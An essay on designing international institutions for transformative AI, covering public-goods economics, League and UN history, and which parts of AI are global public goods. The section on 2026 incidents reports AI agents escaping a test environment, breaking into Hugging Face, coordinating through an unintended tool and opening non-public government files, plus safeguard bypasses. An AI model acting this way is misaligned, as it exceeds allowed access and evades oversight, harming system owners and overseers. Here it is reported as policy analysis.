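# Global public goods and the design of international institutions for transformative AI

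## Transformative AI and how states build international organisations

International institutions for transformative AI are the treaties, organisations and standing forums through which states could jointly govern artificial intelligence powerful enough to remake economies. Few exist yet. The subject draws on the economics of public goods, which explains why people often fail to pay for things that would benefit them all, and on the record of the bodies states have built against common dangers, especially the League of Nations (1920) and the United Nations (1945). Scholars and governments have long argued about who belongs in such bodies, how they can make powerful members keep their commitments, and who gave them the right to decide. The same questions arise for AI, which a small number of companies build, mostly in two countries, and which changes faster than states can negotiate most treaties.

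### Transformative AI and frontier models

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding which kinds of AI to focus on. Under his more detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions. First, AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a change on that scale. Second, they could perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016, at about the cost of human workers. Third, a technology that consists mainly of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of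 the change.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects and need not resemble a human mind. The term is therefore distinct from artificial general intelligence (a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can) and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every domain). A system that only read papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could count as transformative if it sped up science enough.

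The bar for transformative AI is very high, and readers tend to miss this. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, complained that most people who met the definition misunderstood it. The benchmark is the industrial revolution, and economic historians put average growth between the time of Jesus and that revolution at virtually nothing, as Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) report in *A History of Global Governance*. The effects of AI that economists have measured so far are nowhere near the scale of the industrial revolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It also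 cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Nobody can say with confidence whether or when that trend will lead to an economic transition, and because the definition depends on AI's effects, a firm judgement is possible only after they have occurred.

Regulators cannot wait for economic historians to judge whether an AI system was transformative, so lawmakers write rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An unchanged model can drop out of that category when better ones appear, so the law needs a more stable test. California's 2025 statute, SB 53, uses the amount of computation that went into training. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the models covered as those built for general output,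 adaptable to many distinct tasks, and trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The statute has a separate category of large frontier developers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A threshold of this kind is easy to state and, in principle, easy to check, but it is a rough proxy for capability. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly statistical survey of AI, describes a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thanks to better-chosen training data. Parameters and training operations are different quantities, but the example shows that careful training methods can make up for a large difference in size.

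### Who builds the models, owns the compute and makes the chips

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those everywhere else 13. The United States and China therefore account for nearly nine in ten. An earlier count by Stanford HAI, from a February 2026 snapshot of the same database, shows the same pattern with lower totals (50 for the United States and 30 for China). Companies released 87 of the 95 models in that snapshot, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. "Notable" models include historically significant and heavily cited ones as well as the most capable, so fewer organisations build frontier models than these figures suggest.

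Compute, the specialised chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models, is more concentrated still. The United States hosts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%, according to the panel's figures. American firms also build data centres abroad, so location does not show ownership. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of the best-known developers own very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use from cloud companies. These estimates draw on company disclosures and analysts' work, and the Chinese figures leave out smuggled chips.

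The supply chain behind the chips is the most concentrated of all. At three steps, a single firm holds at least 80% of the world market: ASML of the Netherlands in the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan in leading-edge manufacturing, and Nvidia of the United States in chip design. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate, updated in September 2026, that Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

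Most governments therefore depend on systems that they cannot build or inspect. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts, for example, that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after reports that users could bypass a safeguard. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. According to a UN trade body's count, which the panel repeats, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

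Governments that want international rules cite a run of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test accessed outside systems. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes an agent as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot waits for questions. That summer, agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, coordinating through an internal tool not designed for that purpose. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found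 that it had accessed no sensitive personal data. Anthropic reported that its own systems had reached third parties' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. The UN's scientific panel attributed the Hugging Face case to a combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the United Nations press release on its findings, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel also acknowledged that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and it declined to predict a severe loss of control. Still, it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. On the day the panel published its findings, 22 leaders called on states to explore an international institution for frontier AI.

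### From a proposal to a working organisation

States usually create an international organisation by treaty, and the founding of the United Nations illustrates the steps. Officials from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drew up an outline in Washington in the late summer and autumn of 1944. Fifty states then negotiated the text of the Charter in San Francisco and signed it on 26 June 1945. Signing did not by itself bind them to the Charter's duties. Each government still had to ratify the treaty, or formally accept it under its own constitution. In the United States this requires the approval of two thirds of the senators present, and the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. A treaty also sets its own condition for coming into force. The Charter took effect on 24 October 1945, once five named powers and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. By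 then officials in London were planning the secretariat, the permanent staff who answer to the organisation and take no instructions from their home governments. The General Assembly first met in January 1946.

That was quick, and a world war had given states a reason to hurry. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Several never have, so thirty years later it is still not in force. The drafters of any treaty must choose whether to require ratification by the states whose absence would make the agreement worthless. Requiring it protects the other states from binding themselves for nothing, but it also gives each named state a veto over whether the treaty takes effect.

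An organisation needs money as well. UN members pay assessed contributions, which are shares of the regular budget that the General Assembly sets mainly by ability to pay. Many UN bodies also rely on voluntary contributions, which donors can earmark for their own priorities or stop at will.

Not every international instrument goes through ratification, and proposals for AI often run together forms that differ a good deal in law:

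- A binding treaty creates legal duties, but only for the states that ratify it. How heavy the duties are depends on the text. A framework convention, the form that Singapore's foreign minister proposed for AI safeguards in September 2026, typically starts with general duties and leaves the exacting ones to later protocols.
- A declaration states a shared position and creates no legal duty. States can agree on one in days, and none has to consult its parliament. Most General Assembly resolutions have the same standing towards member states: they recommend. The Global Digital Compact, in which all 193 UN members committed themselves in 2024 to closer cooperation on AI, belongs here.
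- A UN specialised agency is an organisation with its own founding treaty, members and budget, tied to the UN by an agreement. The World Health Organization is one. So is the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards and is eighty years older than the UN. Such an agency has the powers that its own treaty gives it and gains no authority over states from the UN's name. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a favourite model for AI proposals, is legally not a specialised agency at all, though it reports to the UN.

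The General Assembly can create a subsidiary body quickly by resolution, without a new treaty or ratification. A diplomat who helped secure the scientific panel told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*) that any member state may propose such a body at any time. The Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and had its first report within a year. A body created this way can study, advise and convene, but it cannot compel a government or a company to give it access.

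### The League and the United Nations side by side

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, was negotiated quickly. According to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, an informal American group began drafting in 1917, and the decisive talks took ten days in February 1919, mostly in the evenings after the Paris Peace Conference's daily sessions. At one point President Woodrow Wilson struck a court of justice out of his adviser's draft and added military sanctions. The leading Allies negotiated the UN Charter more slowly, when the outcome of the Second World War was already clear.

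| | League of Nations | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text in force | Covenant, 10 January 1920 (dissolved April 1946) | Charter, 24 October 1945 |
| Original members | 42 | 51 |
| Full assembly | Assembly: one vote per state; unanimity of those present, with exceptions for procedure and new members | General Assembly: one vote per state; two-thirds majority on important questions, simple majority on others |
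| Smaller council | Council: in 1920, four permanent and four elected members; unanimity except on procedure | Security Council: five permanent and, since the 1960s, ten elected members; nine votes, with no permanent member against, except on procedure |
| Powers over states | Covenant obliged members to cut trade with a member that went to war in breach of it; Council could only recommend military action | Security Council can bind all members, impose sanctions and authorise force; General Assembly can only recommend |
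| Court | Permanent Court of International Justice (1922) | International Court of Justice (1946) |
| Staff | Secretariat under a Secretary-General | Secretariat under a Secretary-General |

The League of Nations and the UN differ most in who holds a veto. For most decisions, Article 5 of the League's Covenant required the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, so each new member added a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that each state independently supports a given proposal 95% of the time. Eight states would then all agree about 66% of the time, and 42 states only about 12%. Real states vote in blocs and bargain beforehand, so the true odds were different, but unanimity still became harder as membership grew. The UN Charter kept the veto for only five states. On the same assumption, those five would all agree about 77% of the time, however many members the UN admits. The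 five also gained immunity from any binding decision that one of them opposed. Lopez-Claros and colleagues consider both the veto and the rule of one vote per country, which gives the smallest state the same voice as the largest, to be basic flaws in the UN's democratic legitimacy.

Anyone designing an international organisation for AI has to answer three questions in order. The first is whether transformative AI, or some part of it, is a global public good, meaning that its benefits reach people in nearly every country, nobody can be kept from using it, and use does not deplete it. How many states have to cooperate, and on what, depends on the answer. The second is what designers can learn about membership, enforcement and legitimacy from the League of Nations, the United Nations and later bodies. The third is which new international organisations for AI states could create in time to matter.

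## What makes a good public, and what makes it global

Whether any part of transformative AI is a global public good depends on two properties that economists use to classify goods, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Rice is rival because Bob and Sally cannot eat the same grain, but both can listen to the same symphony, so music is non-rival. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep people from using it. A landowner can fence a field, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop it shining on the neighbours. Public goods are non-rival and non-excludable, regardless of who supplies them. The streetlight is a public good even if one household pays for it, and a hospital bed is not one even if the state provides it.

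Paul Samuelson founded the modern theory of public goods in 1954 on non-rivalry alone. He set it out in two and a half pages (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*) and called these goods "collective consumption goods". Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Each property can occur without the other, so there are four kinds of good. The table gives one international example of each.

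| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a cargo of crude oil | Common-pool resource: fish in the open ocean |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: an encrypted satellite service | Public good: the eradication of a disease |

Nobody can opt out of a public good or choose how much of it to have. Citizens may disagree about how much national defence they want, but they all get the amount their government provides.

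### How a good can change box

Excludability depends on technology. Radio stations had no practical way to keep anyone from tuning in until digital encryption gave them one. Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, a critique of the term's use at the United Nations, give examples of excludability both falling and rising. File-sharing programs made it harder for record companies to exclude people who had not paid, while London's congestion charge made city streets excludable. So-called terminator genes make plant varieties excludable by making a crop's seeds sterile, so that farmers cannot save seed to replant.

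Law matters as much in determining whether a good is excludable. A car is a private good partly because locks are cheap and police pursue thieves. If a government banned car locks and stopped prosecuting theft, cars would be non-excludable in practice. Law can also make ideas excludable. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an idea that any number of people could use at once. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, lists a cross-border oil reserve as a private good. That is true only once the neighbouring states have agreed who owns what. Until then, each can pump from its own side, and the reserve is a common-pool resource like the fish.

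Rivalry can change too, usually through crowding. One more ship can use a lighthouse without reducing its benefit to others until the sea lane is congested. Whether something is a public good therefore depends on the time, the technology and the laws in force.

### How much of a public good to supply

Samuelson's main result is a condition for supplying the right amount. The marginal benefit of a good is what one more unit is worth to a user, and its marginal cost is what that unit costs to produce. A unit of a private good serves one buyer, so each buyer can compare the price with his or her own benefit. A unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so the benefits have to be added up. With *n* users, supply is efficient at the quantity *Q* where

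MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q).

Suppose that three states could all use the tsunami warnings from a single monitoring station. The station is worth 5 to state A, 3 to state B and 2 to state C, and it costs 8. No state will build it alone, since even A would pay 8 for something worth 5. But the station is worth 10 to the three together, so building it would make them better off by 2 in total. Because a station cannot be built in part, the condition reduces here to whether the summed values exceed the cost. The same test determines how many stations the states should build. If a second station would add half as much warning, it would be worth 2.5, 1.5 and 1, or 5 in total, so at a cost of 8 they should not build it.

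Even if the station is worth building, the states still have to decide how to split the cost. Equal shares of about 2.67 would leave C worse off than having no station. Shares in proportion to value (4, 2.4 and 1.6) would leave all three better off, but they require each state to report honestly what the station is worth to it. B could claim a value of 2 instead of 3. The declared total would then be 9, the station would still be built, and B would pay about 1.78 instead of 2.4. If A also claimed a value of 3 instead of 5, the declared total would fall to 7 and the states would wrongly conclude that the station was not worth building. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, governments that try to tax citizens according to their benefit from a public good face the same problem, because they cannot observe what people really want.

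### Free riding and Olson's privileged group

Free riding is enjoying a good without contributing to it while others pay for it. Cullity sets out the reasoning in *The Free Rider Problem*. If the others produce the good, I get it anyway, and if they don't, my contribution won't be enough to produce it. Either way, I do better by keeping my money. When everyone reasons like this, they can all end up worse off than if they had all paid.

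Cullity distinguishes failing to provide a public good from free riding on it, which people often confuse. If A, B and C each wait for the others to pay, no station exists, so nobody can free ride on it. C would be free riding if A and B together paid the full cost of 8, which equals the station's value to the two of them, and C listened to the warnings without paying.

C is the only one of the three that can realistically hope for this. If A holds out, the station is worth only 5 to B and C together, and if B holds out, it is worth only 7 to A and C. A and B can each see that the project would collapse if they refused. David Hume made this point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought two neighbours could easily agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows that the work stops if he fails to do his part, whereas a thousand neighbours would each look for an excuse to leave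 the work to the rest. Small groups of states can therefore sometimes negotiate to provide a public good that a large group would fail to produce.

A public good can sometimes be supplied without a bargain. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), used the term "privileged group" for a group in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it alone. Suppose the price of a station falls from 8 to 4. A now has reason to build one even if B and C contribute nothing, since it pays 4 for something worth 5. B then gains 3 and C gains 2, while A gains 1 after paying. Blomquist and colleagues note that powerful states may supply some global public goods in this way while pursuing their own interests.

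A privileged group will get some of the good, though often too little. At the new price, a second station is worth building because it would cost 4 and bring the three states a combined benefit of 5. But it is worth only 2.5 to A, so A stops at one. The shortfall is easy to overlook because A has built one station and the other two states benefit from it without paying.

A could also fund the station by excluding states that don't pay. Suppose the station has its original cost of 8, and A can encrypt the warnings and sell access at a price of 2. B and C both buy, so A collects 4. With its own benefit of 5, A comes out 1 ahead and builds the station without a treaty or a common fund. The warnings are now a club good. But a fourth state, D, that values the warnings at only 1 would be excluded. To sell to D, A would have to cut its single price to 1, which would reduce its income from sales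 from 4 to 3. A therefore keeps the price at 2, even though sending D the warnings would cost nothing.

Long and Woolley quote the economist Larry Summers on this dilemma in the case of knowledge. Producers who cannot exclude anyone from using their knowledge produce too little of it, but those who can exclude people do so, and the world then makes too little use of what they know.

### How the idea became global

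Public goods also differ in how far their benefits reach. In *What Are Global Public Goods?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, Chin (2021) gives fireworks as a local example, since anyone within sight can enjoy them, and defence as a national one. A global public good need not benefit every country equally.

Scholars were using the phrase "global public goods" by the early 1990s, but *Global Public Goods* (1999), a book from the United Nations Development Programme, made it popular. In it, Kaul, Grunberg and Stern sought a new rationale for international development cooperation. They argued that governments were already spending money "in the name of aid" on problems such as the ozone hole and financial volatility, which concerned rich countries as much as poor ones. They required a global public good to benefit more than one group of countries, reach several population groups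 and preferably all of them, and serve present generations without harming future ones. They found that few goods were perfectly non-rival and non-excludable, so they also included "impure" public goods, which needed only one of the two properties, and only to some degree.

The category soon grew. The Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?* reproduces a list of ten, drawn from a 2001 report by the UN Secretary-General. The list includes peace and the control of communicable disease, but also respect for national sovereignty and universal access to basic education and health care. A school can turn a child away, and a surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, so schooling and health care are on the list for some reason other than being non-excludable and non-rival.

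Economists meanwhile kept to a narrower idea and refined it. Buchholz and Sandler's literature survey, *Global Public Goods* (2021), uses four properties: non-rivalry, non-excludability, the range over which benefits spill, and the aggregation technology, which is the rule by which separate contributions combine to determine the amount everyone gets. In their account, all four affect how likely states are to supply the good and what kind of intervention would help. Sandler's overview for the UN's economic department, also titled *Global Public Goods* (2023), still counts goods whose benefits are only partly non-rival or partly non-excludable, provided that they affect a large portion of the globe.

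### Goods that nobody can withhold and goods that nobody should

"Global public good" may mean a good that nobody can withhold from any country (the technical sense) or one that nobody ought to withhold (the political sense). Ress's *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* (2013) collects about two dozen definitions, which include both senses. In the economist Scott Barrett's technical definition of 2007, no country can be prevented from enjoying the good once it exists. The European Union used the political sense in 2002, when it described goods to which every individual has "an equal entitlement", whether or not they have paid. People usually assert a moral or legal claim of this kind when somebody is in a position to refuse it.

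The pandemic showed how much the two senses differ. Devex's *The return of global public goods* reports that in April 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the phrase four times in less than five minutes while launching an international effort to develop tests, treatments and vaccines. World leaders used it to insist on equitable access to any vaccine developed with their money. In the technical sense, a dose of vaccine is a private good, because one person's dose cannot go to another and a government can keep its stock at home. If vaccines had been public goods in that sense, leaders would not have needed to demand fair access to them.

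Long and Woolley object that the term slides between such meanings and is better understood as a rhetorical device than as a tool of analysis. Part of their case is that describing a good abstractly can make it look public. Anyone can enjoy "health" without making others less healthy, so health looks like a public good, but health care is rival and excludable. Kaul and her co-editors had separated final goods, such as peace, from the intermediate goods that help to produce them, such as peacekeeping missions. Long and Woolley think this distinction lets private, local and club goods be called global public goods because they contribute to one. They also argue that the concept lumps together problems with different remedies. Ocean fish stocks are depleted because nobody can keep fishing boats out, while patients go without a patented drug because the patent holder can restrict access to it.

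In defence of the concept, Kaul and Ronald Mendoza point out, in a 2003 chapter excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods*, that the properties goods have in practice do not always match the textbook definition. Governments move goods between categories by granting patents or opening archives, so saying that a good ought to be public is a proposal they could carry out. Bodansky (2012), in *What's in a Concept?*, concedes that much of the idea is familiar to lawyers under other names, but credits the literature with showing that global public goods come in different types. Another defence is based on efficiency. One definition in Ress's collection, by David Woodward and Richard Smith, counts a good as global and public if it would be irrational to exclude any nation from it, even one that paid nothing. Excluding State D from the warnings, for example, saved nobody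 anything and wasted a benefit.

The efficiency argument is the most persuasive of these replies, but it covers less than the political use of the term requires. It holds for non-rival goods such as a vaccine's formula, although someone still has to pay for the research. The argument fails for the doses, because sending one to a poor country means that someone elsewhere waits. Fairness and disease control may be excellent reasons to send it anyway, but a government can reject them without misunderstanding the economics.

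The two senses of "public" require different things of an institution. If nobody can withhold the good, the institution needs a way to get states to share the cost. If an owner can withhold it, the institution has to buy it, license it or persuade the owner to release it, and the owner can refuse even if the good has been declared public.

### Public bads

A public bad is a harm that people cannot avoid, and one person's exposure to it does not reduce anyone else's. Air pollution is the standard example. Without collective action, societies get too little of a public good. They also get too much of a public bad, because whoever causes the harm bears only part of it. Suppose a factory earns state A 4 units, and its smoke does 2 units of damage in each of states A, B and C. A gains 2 units on balance and keeps the factory running, while the three states together lose 2. Samuelson's rule also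 applies to public bads. The states should cut pollution until cutting one more unit would cost as much as the total damage it would prevent for everyone.

Preventing a public bad is itself a public good, so states can free ride on it too, though in a different way. Cullity distinguishes cases in which people have to contribute resources from cases in which they have to restrain themselves. A state that doesn't help fund the monitoring station adds nothing to it, but a state that doesn't restrain its pollution keeps making the air worse for everyone. An agreement to prevent a public bad therefore has to deal with states that never joined as well as members that fail to pay.

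The same thing can be a public good to some people and a public bad to others. Long and Woolley mention fireworks, which please some spectators and distress those who hate loud bangs. Their more important example is national defence, the textbook public good. One country's military spending may protect everyone inside its borders while making its neighbours less secure, so a national public good can be a public bad internationally.

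## Which parts of transformative AI are global public goods

AI involves several goods, and they do not all belong in the same box of the four-box table. A chip, the model that runs on it, a paper on how to make the model safe, and a world without an AI disaster each have to be assessed separately for rivalry and excludability.

### Compute and access to closed models

Compute is clearly a private good, because a chip that is training one model cannot train another at the same time, and its owner can refuse to rent it out. Blomquist and colleagues classify research funding and specialised talent as private goods too.

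Closed models are harder to classify. The developer keeps the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) on servers it controls and lets customers send requests. The weights are non-rival, since one file can serve any number of people. But every answer uses chip time, so access can get crowded.

The best evidence that a supplier can withhold access is the US directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government's letter arrived three days after the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive applied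 to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

Access returned in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June the commerce secretary waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Four days later the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations, which makes it a club good.

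Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also went first to partners the administration had approved. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export-control agency, later told Congress that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

The episode also shows two limits on exclusion. First, a supplier can exclude a group only if it can tell who belongs to it, which is why Americans lost access too. Second, withholding a model denies users an ability only while nobody else offers a close substitute. The government was worried because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company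 tested could produce the same demonstration, including several of its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, and Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. If Anthropic is right, though, the directive withheld a model while the same ability remained available elsewhere.

### Openly released weights

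A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone can copy the file without leaving less for others, and Biometric Update points out that nobody can recall the weights once the provider has released them. Released weights are therefore a global public good in the technical sense, and the closest "AI itself" comes to being one. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, though Xinhua is a state news agency and one user may download many times.

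People still need private goods to use this public one, including chips to run a large model and an internet connection to download it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites an estimate that two billion people have no internet access. Releasing one version also doesn't commit a developer to releasing the next, so a country that relies on open models can keep the ones it has but may find that better ones are closed.

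Nobody can keep released weights from criminals either. Concordia AI, a safety organisation with offices in Beijing and Singapore, described reducing the risks of open-weight models as an open problem in its summary of a Singapore workshop. One idea from the workshop was to prevent people from retraining a model for malicious purposes. Until someone finds a reliable way to do that, the same weights can be a public good for a hospital and a source of public bads when criminals use them.

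### Research, test results and discoveries

Knowledge is non-rival, so whether safety research is a public good depends on whether others can be excluded from it. Blomquist and colleagues think that companies can withhold safety research for a while, for example through intellectual property, but that it eventually influences practice across the field, where open publication has been the norm. That norm could change. Applying the research also takes expert staff, who are scarce.

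Evaluation results are easy to withhold, as the Fable 5 case shows. The government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern, so Anthropic had to work out what the government believed about the company's model. Anthropic has since promised US officials, but not foreign governments, that it will notify them of significant jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards) and send them its threat reports before publication.

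Withholding some of this information can be justified, because a report that includes a working exploit helps attackers as well as defenders. Biometric Update describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University under which evaluators would keep such findings confidential. The general lesson of an incident could then be public while the dangerous details stayed inside a club, at least until the people affected had fixed the fault.

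Scientific discoveries made with AI can also be kept secret or released. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two older inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The device became standard only after a Flemish surgeon published his own version in 1723. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design royalty-free. Both designs were non-rival, and their owners decided who could use them. AI may speed up discovery enormously without changing that. A published proof will be a public good, a patented drug formula will be a club good until the patent expires, and the pills will be private goods.

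### The absence of an AI catastrophe

If an AI system beyond human control could do severe damage in every country, preventing that damage would be the purest global public good on the list. No state could be excluded from the protection, and one person's safety would not reduce anyone else's.

Protection against an AI catastrophe is a global public good only if the catastrophe would be global. Protection against a local disaster may instead be a national public good or a club good. For example, an attack that used AI to shut down one country's power grid might leave other countries untouched, and the software fixes that would have stopped it could go only to allies. Mythos 5 went to selected partners for this kind of defensive work.

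| Part of AI | Rival? | Excludable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Access to a closed model | Only when crowded | Yes | Club good |
| Openly released weights | No | No, for the version released | Global public good, but attackers benefit too |
| Safety research | No | Until publication | Club good, then global public good |
| Evaluation results and incident reports | No | Until publication | Club good, then global public good; exploitable details may have to stay in the club |
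| Scientific discoveries made with AI | No, though products often are | Through secrecy or patents | Club good, then global public good |
| Absence of a worldwide AI catastrophe | No | No | Global public good |
| Protection against a local AI disaster | Not usually | Often | National public good or club good |

### The argument that AI safety is a global public good

The argument that AI safety is a global public good starts from the possibility of a worldwide catastrophe. A group of scientists and policy experts made this argument in Venice in September 2024, at the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading researchers from China and the West. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of computing's Turing Award, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*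 (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues directly from the "global nature of these risks" to the need to recognise AI safety as a global public good and work towards governing the risks globally.

That step skips a good deal. Blomquist, Siegel and fourteen co-authors, from institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment, supplied much of the missing reasoning in March 2025. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

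1. Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm far beyond the country that built it.
2. Protection against that harm would benefit everyone. Nobody could be excluded from it, and it would not run out.
3. A company or state that pays for protection bears the cost but receives only part of the benefit.
4. Companies and states acting separately will therefore provide too little protection.
5. States should therefore cooperate to provide more.

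In the first premise, the Venice scientists hold that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist. One can accept this without predicting a catastrophe, just as a homeowner can value fire insurance while expecting the house to be standing next year.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "AI safety" means. If it means a world without an AI catastrophe, the premise follows from the first. But people also use the phrase for the measures used to prevent one, such as tests, technical methods and shutdown mechanisms, and a developer can keep many of those to itself. Blomquist and colleagues draw this distinction between a "core" good and the tools for providing it, but they overlook it elsewhere when they write that the global public good framing would imply that safety knowledge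 and practices be "universally accessible". That is the political sense of "global public good". Even if no country could be excluded from a world without catastrophe, it does not follow that every laboratory must publish its methods.

The same ambiguity runs through the four statements from 2024 that they compare in their appendix. They interpret the Venice statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as the public good, although the scientists base their argument on how far the risks reach and make no such claim about protocols. In the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed that September, the good is scientific understanding of AI. In a report released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July, it is the capacity to govern AI. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI counted several layers of public goods, from knowledge to infrastructure.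 The four groups largely disagree about which tools matter, but they could all want the same core good.

Participants in a workshop on the paper suggested human agency, meaning people's ability to make their own choices, as another candidate. Blomquist and colleagues list it as non-excludable, which is hard to accept because a government could use AI to control its own citizens while people in other countries remained free. Agency may matter more than anything else on the list without being a global public good.

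The third and fourth premises make an economic claim about incentives, which two of the objections below dispute. The fifth premise also depends on no state finding it worthwhile to pay for enough protection alone.

### "AI as a public good" in Chinese and UN documents

Chinese leaders and some UN documents use the term for AI itself, or for help with using it. In July 2026, five weeks after the US directive, President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that China was "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI", according to Xinhua's English report. He was announcing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had founded the day before. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes the organization as a step to "make AI an international public good that benefits all".

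Taken together, the goods Xi offered are public in the political sense, because the offer concerns what poorer countries ought to receive and China would decide how much to provide. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years. These are private goods, since a place taken by one official is unavailable to another. He also promised 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU, which is a club good because China can exclude other countries from it. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that he also encouraged open-source development, and open weights do meet the technical definition of a public good. The Straits Times' *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* describes China as seeking to position itself as a more reliable partner in AI than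 the United States.

UN language is more mixed. The High-Level Advisory Body argued in 2024 that pooling scientific knowledge at the global level would allow "joint investment in a global public good". This is close to the technical sense, since shared findings are non-rival and hard to withhold after publication. The Manhattan Declaration is not a UN document, but its signatories launched it during the UN General Assembly. It leans towards the political sense. According to Blomquist and colleagues, it promotes AI as a "global public good" and connects AI with the UN's development goals in health and education. Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." He was asking for a share in decisions, which a country could lack even if it had free use of every AI model.

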